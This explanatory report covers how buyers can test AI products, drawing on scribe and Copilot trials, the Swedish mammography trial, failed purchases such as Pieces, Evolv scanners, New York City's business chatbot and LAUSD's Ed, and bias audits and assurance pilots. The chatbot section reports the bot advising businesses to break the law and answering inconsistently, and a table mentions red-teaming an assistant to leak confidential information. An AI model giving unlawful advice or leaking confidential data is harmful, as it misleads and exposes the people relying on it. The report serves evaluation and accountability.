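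UCLA ran the trial to help it choose a product for its whole health system, according to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah. The trial provides weak evidence for choosing Nabla over DAX. *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that Nabla users saved 7.8% more time than DAX users in a direct comparison, with an interval from 0.1% to 15.5%.

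At UW Health, the time saved depended partly on how the researchers handled extreme values. Time on notes fell by 0.36 hours a day, or by 0.34 when they excluded the top 0.5% of observations. Work outside clinic hours also seemed to fall, but the drop was no longer significant when they excluded the top 3%. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* put the time saved on notes at 30 minutes a day, although 0.36 hours is about 22 minutes.

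The effects on burnout are less certain than those on logged time because clinicians knew whether they had a scribe, and those who liked it may have answered more favorably. UW Health's burnout score fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. At UCLA, doctors with DAX reported less exhaustion even though it hardly changed their logged time, possibly because they no longer had to remember each conversation. These results are still better evidence than *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study with no comparison group, in which the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Several of that study's authors disclosed ties to Abridge, according to HealthDay's *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Linked to Reduction in Burnout*.

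Neither trial established how many notes contained a serious error. UCLA's doctors said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns. They also reported one mild safety event. At UW Health, an AI grader gave 7,966 notes an average of 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy, but the average could be that high even if a few notes were dangerous.

### Office assistants

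Microsoft ran a much larger lottery for its office assistant, Copilot. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used activity logs from Outlook, Teams and Word to follow 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. Each firm could buy only 300 licences at the time and agreed to give out at least 50 of them at random among at least twice as many workers.

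Workers who won a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, down from 11.7, and answered about as many emails as before. Their time in meetings didn't change. They finished documents written with colleagues about 42 hours sooner, compared with an average of 288 hours from start to finish. The licence had no clear effect on documents they wrote alone.

The study's summary also gives a larger saving, 3.6 hours a week, for people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks. The calculation behind it is roughly:

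effect on regular users = effect of winning a licence ÷ increase in the share of regular users

3.6 ≈ 1.3 ÷ 0.36

Winning a licence turned about 36% of workers into regular users, and the formula attributes the whole saving to them. If occasional users also saved some time, the estimate of 3.6 hours per regular user is too high. For a firm that pays for everyone's licence, 1.3 hours is the more relevant figure for budgeting.

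Results from logs also depend on what someone decides to count. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that licence holders spent only 12 minutes a week less reading email. The later analysis measured sessions, which also include writing replies and continue until the worker has gone 15 minutes without opening an email. If someone reads one email at 9:00 and another at 9:12, the time between them counts as email time even if the person was working on a budget. Workers with Copilot dealt with email in fewer blocks, which would reduce the measured session time even if they read for just as long.

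The choice of measure matters to a buyer. The Australian Treasury's break-even was 13 minutes saved a week, so one measure puts the value of the email saving just below the cost of a licence and the other puts it at six times the cost. Copilot may also save time on other tasks. The researchers couldn't see what anyone wrote, so they couldn't tell whether the work got better or worse.

### Logged and self-reported time

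*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews two randomized trials that compared programmers' own estimates with measured times. The table also includes a non-randomized study of doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026).

| People | What they thought | What the researchers measured |
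|---|---|---|
| 16 experienced programmers working on their own projects | AI cut their time by 20% | They took 19% longer |
| Freelance programmers doing one set exercise | AI made them about 35% more productive | They finished 56% faster |
| 252 doctors with an AI scribe | 87% said it cut their time on notes | Time fell on average, but doctors who reported bigger savings hadn't reliably saved more |

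The first trial used AI tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of current ones. The misjudgment still matters for any pilot that relies on surveys. Since the two groups of programmers were wrong in opposite directions, a buyer can't correct survey results by subtracting a fixed percentage.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Trials of medical tools can also measure what happens to patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomized about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

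| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. This is strong evidence that a screening service like Sweden's can replace many second readings with AI without missing more cancers.

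Cancers that appear between screenings matter because they include those the radiologists missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the researchers narrowly met their goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, a difference of roughly 80. Between screenings, about 82 cancers appeared with AI and 93 without it, a difference of only about 11. Some of the extra cancers found with AI would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. It will take longer to learn whether finding them early saves lives.

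### Cost, rare outcomes and replaced products

Even this trial was too small to confirm a 12% reduction in cancers diagnosed between screenings. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, it would have needed about 590,000 women in each group instead of 53,000. No single hospital could run a trial that large. The same problem arises with any rare harm, such as an AI-drafted note that leads to a fatal prescription.

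Licences are often a small part of a trial's cost. Before UW Health's trial began, professional coders spent nearly 600 hours checking whether the diagnoses in the notes matched those on the bills. They found that coding accuracy had fallen from 79% to 35% after the hospital simplified its note template when it introduced the scribe. Accuracy recovered after staff restored the list of diagnoses and retrained users. A smaller buyer could check 100 notes and still notice a drop of that size.

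Products also change faster than journals publish. The UCLA trial ended in January 2025, and its results appeared in a journal that November. In between, Microsoft combined DAX with its dictation software in a new product, Dragon Copilot (Imaging Technology News, 2025). A product can change during a trial too. Afshar and Baumann point out that the vendor controls the scribe and doesn't have to announce updates, so UW Health checked every two weeks for sudden changes in use and in time spent on notes.

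Agents need a different trial design. Lobentanzer uses "agentic" broadly, and the trials in the review mostly tested coding assistants and scribes whose output a person checks. A buyer can randomize an agent's cases instead of its users. For example, a housing office could randomly send half of its repair requests to an agent and half to staff, then compare waiting times and wrongly cancelled visits. But if the agent takes the earliest appointments, tenants in the staff group will wait longer and the agent will look better than it is. Randomly assigning whole weeks to the agent or to staff reduces that problem, but the trial then has to run for more weeks.

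### Using another organization's trial

Most buyers will have to rely on trials that others have run, which is sensible for many products. A clinic with eight doctors is too small to measure a saving of 23 seconds per note, as UCLA could. The clinic then has to judge whether UCLA's result applies to its own doctors.

The review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pools studies of AI scribes. Its 95% prediction intervals for burnout, which estimate the range of effects to expect in a new setting, include the possibility of no effect. A hospital could therefore buy a scribe that reduced burnout elsewhere and see no benefit.

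How much people use the product is one reason. In Microsoft's experiment, average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. The firm a worker belonged to accounted for 26% of the variation in use, and the industry for less than 5%, so a bank can't assume that its staff will behave like another bank's. A buyer can adjust for use with a simple formula:

daily saving = saving per visit with the tool × share of visits with the tool × visits per day

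UCLA doctors used Nabla in 30% of visits, so the average saving of 23 seconds works out to about 78 seconds per visit with the tool. At 20 visits a day, use in 71% of visits would save about 18 minutes, close to what UW Health found with Abridge. The match may be a coincidence, because the products differed and doctors may use a scribe first where it helps most. But Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a similar pattern in a non-randomized study of more than 1,800 scribe users at five US institutions. The users saved 16 minutes a day on average, and those who used a scribe in over half of their visits saved about three times as much as the rest.

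The result also depends on what the product replaces. In a pilot listed in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, emergency doctors spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's note with Abridge but 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. A screening service that already uses one radiologist per mammogram has no second reading to save, so Sweden's 44% saving doesn't apply to it. Results also vary with the staff. In San Francisco, the doctors who had been slowest at writing notes gained most, so a clinic whose doctors already write notes quickly should expect a smaller gain.

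A buyer should therefore look for a trial of the same version, with similar staff and the same starting point, and then check locally whatever differs. The clinic with eight doctors, for example, could measure after a month how often they use the scribe. If they use it in only 15% of visits, the UCLA result suggests each doctor would save about four minutes a day.

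## Failed deployments and misleading claims in official records

When an AI purchase goes badly enough, auditors, regulators and reporters sometimes reconstruct what the vendor promised and what the buyer checked. Four US cases are documented in detail: software that summarizes hospital patients' notes, a weapons scanner for schools, a city chatbot for businesses and a school district's assistant for students. In the first three, the buyers could have learned a good deal from a test costing about $15,000 or less, but in the fourth, the school district needed a review by an accountant instead.

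### An error rate too low for a hospital to check

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment. In August 2023, the company announced that the software had written more than a million summaries, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023). The announcement's heading gave the rate as "<.001" without a percent sign. As a proportion, .001 is 0.1%, but read as a percentage, it is 100 times lower. The company later advertised the lower rate.

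| Rate | Where Pieces used it | Severe errors per million summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.1% | Announcement, August 2023 | Up to 1,000 |
| Less than 1 per 100,000 | Advertising that Texas later investigated | Up to 10 |
| Less than 1 per million | Target in the 2023 announcement | Up to 1 |

Pieces said in 2023 that its error rate was falling rapidly, so the second figure may reflect a better product. But both figures depend on what counts as "severe". Pieces rated severity with its own system, and other companies had no common system to compare it with. D Magazine left out the word "severe" and reported that just 0.1% of the summaries had errors.

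Test results can vary greatly depending on which errors are counted. Doctors at Stanford who gave feedback on 100 summaries from a different AI tool found hallucinations in 2%, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%, according to MacKenzie in *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 2% hallucination rate without mentioning the other errors.

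Pieces also compared its rate with studies in which up to 10% of patients' medical records contained serious factual errors. That comparison is unfair to the people who write the records, because a long record has far more room for a mistake than a short summary. According to D Magazine, the software reduces as many as 6,000 pages to 150 words.

The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces and settled with the company in 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces live patient data at the time. In announcing the settlement, the Texas Attorney General (2024) called the advertised figures "likely inaccurate" but gave no corrected rate. The settlement carried no fine. For five years, Pieces must explain what any advertised measure means and how the company calculated it, and tell customers about the product's known limits and risks.

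Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. The company says it reported its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's announcement misrepresented their agreement, which it says never mentioned the safety of its products. Neither side has published a recount of the hallucinations, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the advertised rate was.

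The settlement announcement doesn't describe what the hospitals had tested. In the company's 2023 announcement, one hospital's chief medical officer praised the low percentage of edits clinicians made to the summaries. A low edit rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because busy doctors edit only the mistakes they notice.

No hospital could have confirmed the advertised rate of less than one severe error per 100,000 summaries. By the rule of three, it would have had to check 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* describes a study in which clinicians took 92 minutes to check one AI summary thoroughly. At that speed, checking 300,000 would occupy about 230 clinicians for a year.

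Pieces could hardly have checked that many summaries by hand either, so a hospital should have made the small effort of asking how many summaries people had read in full, who had chosen them and what counted as a severe error. If software had picked out suspicious summaries for people to check, for example, the rate would leave out any error the software missed.

A hospital could also have checked 100 summaries itself in about 150 hours, or $15,000 if a clinician's time costs $100 an hour. At the advertised rate, the chance of finding at least one severe error among them is about 0.1%, so finding one would have been a good reason to doubt the claim. Finding none would have been much weaker evidence for the claim, because the hospital would still have a 61% chance of that result if the true rate were one in 200.

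Hospitals still bought the product after the settlement. MetroHealth, one of the health systems that later tested Epic's revised sepsis model, chose Pieces in April 2025 (MetroHealth, 2025). Smarter Technologies bought Pieces that September.

### Weapons scanners in schools

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use AI to distinguish weapons from harmless objects such as keys and laptops. By late 2024 its Express scanners were in more than 800 US schools. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that Evolv deceived customers by claiming that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

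In October 2022, a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a scanner had reportedly missed. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, according to the FTC. This apparently happened in Utica, New York, where the district cancelled its contract. NBC Chicago found reports of later stabbings at schools with the scanners in Columbus, Ohio, and Buffalo, New York. The Columbus stabbing came two months after the district signed a $3 million contract.

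Like the X-ray tool and the sepsis model, a scanner has a threshold. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes the central allegation that the scanners didn't reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that at settings that caught more of them, the false alarm rate rose to as much as 50%. A vendor could therefore demonstrate good detection at one setting and short queues at another, even if no single setting offered both. If two of 1,000 students carry a weapon and half of the others set off the scanner, staff have to search about 500 people to find the two.

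Evolv had also advertised a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which it called a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the test and worked with the center to remove negative information from the report. Evolv had also sponsored lunches at the center's conferences. A school that relied on the report would have thought the results were independent.

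The center's test had found serious weaknesses. At a football stadium in Columbus in 2021, the scanners missed two small handguns and detected knives only 58% of the time, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies*.

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars the company from making claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs or test results unless it has reliable evidence for them. Evolv also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, though without a refund. Commissioner Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but opposed the right to cancel, and Commissioner Ferguson thought that right was at the very edge of the FTC's authority.

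Schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying could not cancel under the order, presumably because they had seen how the scanners worked. But a pilot like that mainly reveals false alarms, because staff can count the bag searches that turn up nothing but not the knives that the scanners miss.

To measure how many weapons its scanner misses, a school has to send some through on purpose. With no pupils in the building, a police officer and two staff members could walk through repeatedly with knives and unloaded guns hidden among the laptops and binders pupils normally carry. They would then repeat the walks on the same setting with only the harmless items. A scanner that detects knives 58% of the time would have only a 0.4% chance of catching all ten in ten independent passes. The test would take the three of them about half a day and cost $1,200 at $100 an hour each.

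A school should also check the labour claim. The Granite School District in Utah pays $280,000 for a four-year lease on its scanners and $250,000 a year for staff to run them, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Staff account for nearly four-fifths of the cost over four years.

Granite calls the scanners an "effective deterrent" and says the number of weapons brought to school has fallen. It may be right, since pupils who expect a scanner may leave a knife at home. But if the district counts only the weapons its staff find, a scanner that misses knives would also lower the count.

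According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, Evolv's interim chief executive said that the case concerned past marketing language and that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". Some customers were evidently satisfied, as Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reports. A few months earlier, the FTC had announced five other actions over deceptive AI claims under the name Operation AI Comply. Schools that bought in April 2022 had signed more than two and a half years before the FTC's order against Evolv.

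### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The city built it on Microsoft's cloud platform with help from contractors. *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (City of New York, 2023) described it as a pilot, but anyone could use it, so the people testing it were business owners who might act on its answers.

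In early 2024, reporters found that New York City's chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (The Markup, 2024) and *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) both report that the city kept it online. According to The Markup, the city's website began telling visitors not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. That warning left business owners with little reason to ask the chatbot about the rules.

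Eric Adams, then the mayor, argued that the chatbot needed real-world use to improve. That is a fair argument for testing on real questions, but the city could have shown the answers only to its own staff at first. Instead, in March 2025 it expanded the chatbot to cover city services in general.

When the New York City comptroller asked what testing the city's technology office had done, the office produced a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) says the summary was too vague to show whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

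The auditors tried the chatbot themselves in 2025. When they asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It also failed to help with a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the answer. The auditors didn't publish an error rate from their own questions, so these examples show that the chatbot was inconsistent but not how often.

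The technology office disagreed with the findings and said the chatbot was more than 95% accurate, with almost no hallucinations. Both sides used many of the same records.

| | City's figure | Auditors' figure | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Over 95% | 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025 | The city divided by prompts recorded, the auditors by questions asked |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% | 71% | The city divided by all responses, the auditors by the 70 people who left a rating |

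Suppose residents ask 1,000 questions, the log records 930 of them, and reviewers mark 890 answers as accurate. The chatbot's accuracy would be 96% by the city's method (890 of 930) and 89% by the auditors' (890 of 1,000). The city also left out answers that its reviewers had marked as having "room for improvement".

Neither the city's feedback figure nor the auditors' is a good measure of accuracy. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 50 of the 70 who rated an answer were unhappy with it. The city counts everyone who didn't reply as satisfied, while the auditors' figure covers only about 3% of the questions and probably includes the most annoyed users. A shopkeeper may also give a thumbs up to a confident but wrong answer about the law.

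A better test would have started with about 100 questions on which the law is clear, such as whether an employer may keep part of its workers' tips. City agencies could have written the answers in about 25 hours. Asking each question three times, with some spelling mistakes, would produce 300 answers. If two people each graded every answer, at five minutes per answer, grading would take about 50 hours in total. At $100 an hour, the 75 hours of work would cost about $7,500. Even at 92.7% accuracy, the city should expect about seven wrong answers per 100 questions, and a lawyer could have judged which of them might get a business fined.

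The chatbot's foundations alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), so the test would have added a little over 1% to that cost. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to shut the chatbot down, citing its cost of around half a million dollars. In January 2026 a spokesperson had no date for its removal.

The audit also covered MyCity, the wider project to put city services on one website, which had cost New York more than $100 million. The city had paid one contractor $2.5 million for work that was supposed to include a roadmap, detailed project plans and cost estimates, but couldn't show the auditors that it had received them. The auditors also asked for the analysis behind the decision to build MyCity instead of buying an existing product, but never received it. The technology office rejected all seven of their recommendations,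 including one to test the chatbot by deliberately trying to make it fail, which the office said it already did.

### Los Angeles schools and AllHere

In March 2024 Alberto Carvalho, then superintendent of Los Angeles schools, introduced a chatbot called Ed as a personal assistant for students. "We know it will succeed," he told parents and students, according to The Markup's *California's Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI Deals* (2024). Three months later, AllHere, the start-up that built Ed, laid off more than half its staff, and the district shelved the chatbot. The district had already paid about $3 million of a five-year, $6 million contract, according to LA School Report.

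The district chose its vendor through a request for proposals that a spokesperson described as "rigorous and competitive," according to LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD’s AI chatbot, fails*. The spokesperson also said that no existing product did what the district wanted. The district therefore couldn't test a finished product before choosing a vendor, so its choice depended more on what it knew about the company.

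AllHere later went bankrupt, and prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and identity theft. In February 2026 the FBI searched the homes of Carvalho and a consultant who had worked with AllHere, according to Fortune (2026) and other outlets. Carvalho has denied taking part in choosing AllHere. When Government Technology covered the searches, prosecutors had not charged Carvalho or the consultant, and the search warrant documents were sealed. Carvalho resigned in June 2026, according to *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026).

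District leaders met AllHere's chief executive and a consultant months before the district approved the contract, according to *LAUSD's $6.2M AI Chatbot Deal Faces FBI Probe*, a summary by the Educational Freedom Institute, which promotes school choice. Buyers often meet vendors while researching a market, so a meeting alone isn't evidence of wrongdoing, but it becomes a problem if other bidders don't get the same chance.

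No accuracy test would have detected any of this, because the district would still have lost its supplier in June even if Ed had answered 98 of 100 student questions correctly in March. The district refused to answer questions about how well Ed had performed, so the case provides almost no evidence about the chatbot's quality.

An accountant could have examined AllHere's finances before the district signed. Because a struggling company may supply misleading figures, the accountant would have needed to get audited accounts directly from the auditor and call the customers AllHere listed. A week of this work at $200 an hour would have cost $8,000, about 0.1% of the contract. It might not have uncovered a determined fraud, but it could have shown how few months AllHere could survive without new money. The district could also have limited its loss by paying in smaller stages as AllHere delivered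 working parts of the product.

Keierleber (2024) reported in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* that a former AllHere engineer, Chris Whiteley, had alleged that the company misused students' data, and that the district's inspector general had opened an inquiry. The district replied that its contract barred AllHere from storing data outside the United States without permission, according to LA School Report's *Whistleblower*. A contract term can't show where the data went, so privacy required a different check. A technician could have created a fictional student, asked Ed a question and traced which companies' servers received the student's details.

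The district also said that it owned Ed, whatever happened to AllHere. Owning Ed didn't keep it running, because the people who knew how to maintain it had worked for AllHere.

### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

All four purchases became public through events such as a stabbing, a bankruptcy, a newspaper's test or an official investigation. A hospital whose summaries are accurate has no reason to issue a report about them, and a school that rejects a scanner after a half-day test doesn't make the news. The record is therefore useful for learning how purchases fail, but not for estimating how often they do.

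NBC Chicago found stabbings at three schools that used Evolv's scanners, which were in more than 800 schools. These figures don't give the scanners' failure rate, because they leave out weapons that got through but were never used, and weapons that students left at home because of the scanners.

Official records also omit failures that nobody notices or reports. A doctor may never discover that a summary left out an allergy, and a business owner may follow bad advice for years without an inspection. Private companies can cancel a disappointing contract without telling anyone, while city governments and school districts have auditors and answer to voters, so the records probably overstate public buyers' share of failures. Audits don't fully correct for these gaps because auditors choose what to examine. New York's comptroller, for example, examined a chatbot that reporters had already been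 criticizing for more than a year.

All four products mainly informed or warned people, so the cases also offer little guidance on how often agents take harmful actions.

An auditor could estimate the failure rate much more accurately by randomly sampling 50 of the AI contracts a city signed in one year. For each one, the auditor would find out what the city had tested before signing, run a small test of the product on recent cases, and check two years later whether anyone still used it.

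## Third-party assurance: audits and certificates

Third-party assurance is an audit, test or certificate from a body that is neither buyer nor seller. A buyer without technical staff has good reason to want this outside check, but the seller may have influenced it. Evolv advertised an outside center's test of its weapons scanners, and the FTC later alleged that the company had helped design the test. Firms also sell several different services as third-party assurance, and some of these never measure how well the product works.

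### Certificates, legal audits and product tests

Suppose an employer wants software that ranks job applicants, and the vendor offers a certificate of compliance with the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, a bias audit, and a report from a testing firm.

| Document | What the assessor examined | What the employer can infer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records for its AI work | The vendor has a process for finding and fixing problems | How often this product is wrong |
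| Bias audit required by law | The figures that the law asks for | How the tool did on those figures, with the data the auditor used | Everything the law doesn't ask about |
| Test in the employer's own setting | The product's output on cases like the employer's | Roughly how often this version makes mistakes in this use | Later versions, and what staff do with the output |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in 2023, for how an organization manages its AI work. It sets no minimum accuracy. A vendor whose tool is right 80% of the time can hold a certificate if the vendor has assessed the risk, recorded its decisions and followed its own procedures. A certificate may also cover only some of a vendor's offices or products, so a buyer should check its scope.

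Certifiers also need checking, and in the UK a national body called UKAS confirms that they are competent. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), UKAS was still piloting these checks for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2025. A buyer can learn more than the certificate shows by asking the vendor for an example of a fault that its process caught in this product, and what the vendor did next.

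### New York City's bias audits

New York City has the longest public record of mandatory AI audits. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or selects people for hiring or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have been notified. The employer must hire an auditor with no financial stake in the outcome. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

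The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = share of the group selected ÷ share of the most-selected group selected

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the employer may face a discrimination claim under other laws.

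The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. Software that chose applicants at random would do very well on it, because with enough applicants every group would be selected at about the same rate.

For tools that give scores, the law's impact ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large difference at the top. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.05 ÷ 0.15 = 0.33.

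### The search for published audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched for the audits a few months after the law took effect, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. A tool is covered only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, for example by counting for more than any other factor. Each employer decides whether its own use of a tool meets that test, so two companies could use the same software and reach opposite conclusions. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up message, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether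 the employer needed one.

The published audits showed good results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with the law for *Auditing Work*, and some auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. If they are right, the published audits overrepresent good results. An employer with a bad result may risk a fine of at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation rather than publish evidence that could be used in a lawsuit.

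### What 116 audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every published audit they could find, and by November 2024 they had 116, in 44 reports. In this larger set, 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier figure because one audit can report many ratios and is counted if any of them is below 0.8.

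The data behind the ratios were often a poor guide to what a particular employer's applicants would experience. The law lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer could therefore publish an audit based on few or none of its own applicants, and readers often couldn't tell.

About 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of records of real applicants. In some of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results gave no information about the tool.

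Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, so the ratio for women is 0.9. The sex of another 200 applicants is unknown. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected every one, the true figures would be:

450 ÷ 1,200 = 37.5% of women selected

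37.5% ÷ 50% = 0.75

If the tool had selected all 200, the ratio would be 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that reported the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, as the researchers acknowledge, because the missing applicants won't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

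Some vendors and auditors still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that an audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. An auditing firm reported whether tools had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

An employer that receives a bias audit should ask how many of the applicants were its own, how many were missing from the calculation, and whether the cut-off matches the one it plans to use. After a few months of use, it can also calculate the ratios itself with only a spreadsheet, although ratios for small groups will be unstable.

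### The state's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported on how well New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The state auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the city had missed, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The possible violations are hard to confirm because employers have discretion over which tools the law covers.

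According to the comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The city had relied mainly on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them don't know to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and gains from stricter enforcement.

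### Singapore's assurance pilot

Singapore tried a form of testing closer to what a buyer needs. In February 2025, the regulator IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began pairing organizations that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes 17 products and 16 testing firms, about half from Singapore and the rest from eight other places. The products included a hospital's tool for summarizing medical reports, a bank's email writer and an airport chatbot. The testers had to examine the whole product, not just the language model inside it.

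Many of the testers combined several methods:

| Method | Products | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated situations, including unusual ones | 10 | Invented travellers with varied questions for Changi Airport's chatbot |
| Cases specific to the product | 9 | Past patient records for Changi General Hospital's summary tool |
| Red teaming | 7 | Attempts to make a manufacturer's assistant reveal confidential information |
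| Standard benchmarks | 5 | General checks for harmful content |

Benchmarks came last because they couldn't measure whether an assistant answered correctly from an organization's own documents. Finding or creating suitable test data was a major difficulty in 13 of the 17 cases. Organizations that hired a specialist still needed their own experts to choose which risks to test, supply correct answers and check the automated grading.

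The hospital test shows what a specialist can add. The tool extracted facts from a patient's reports and recommended when the patient should have the next check-up. The hospital began by comparing the tool's final summary with a doctor's. Its tester, SoftServe, added two steps. It compared the extracted facts with a correct list, then ran those facts through the published medical guideline, which works like a decision tree, to see what the tool should have recommended. If the tool recommended a check-up in five years instead of three, the hospital could tell whether the tool had misread the reports or misapplied the guideline.

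Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Most of the tests used a few hundred cases. At $100 an hour, 50 to 100 hours of work costs $5,000 to $10,000, which a mid-sized organization buying a product for several years can afford.

Specialists can get their statistics wrong too. In a guest article in the pilot's report, the co-founder of one testing firm, Guardrails AI, wrote that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time "with 99.99% confidence" takes about 10,000 prompts. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 independent prompts is:

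1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

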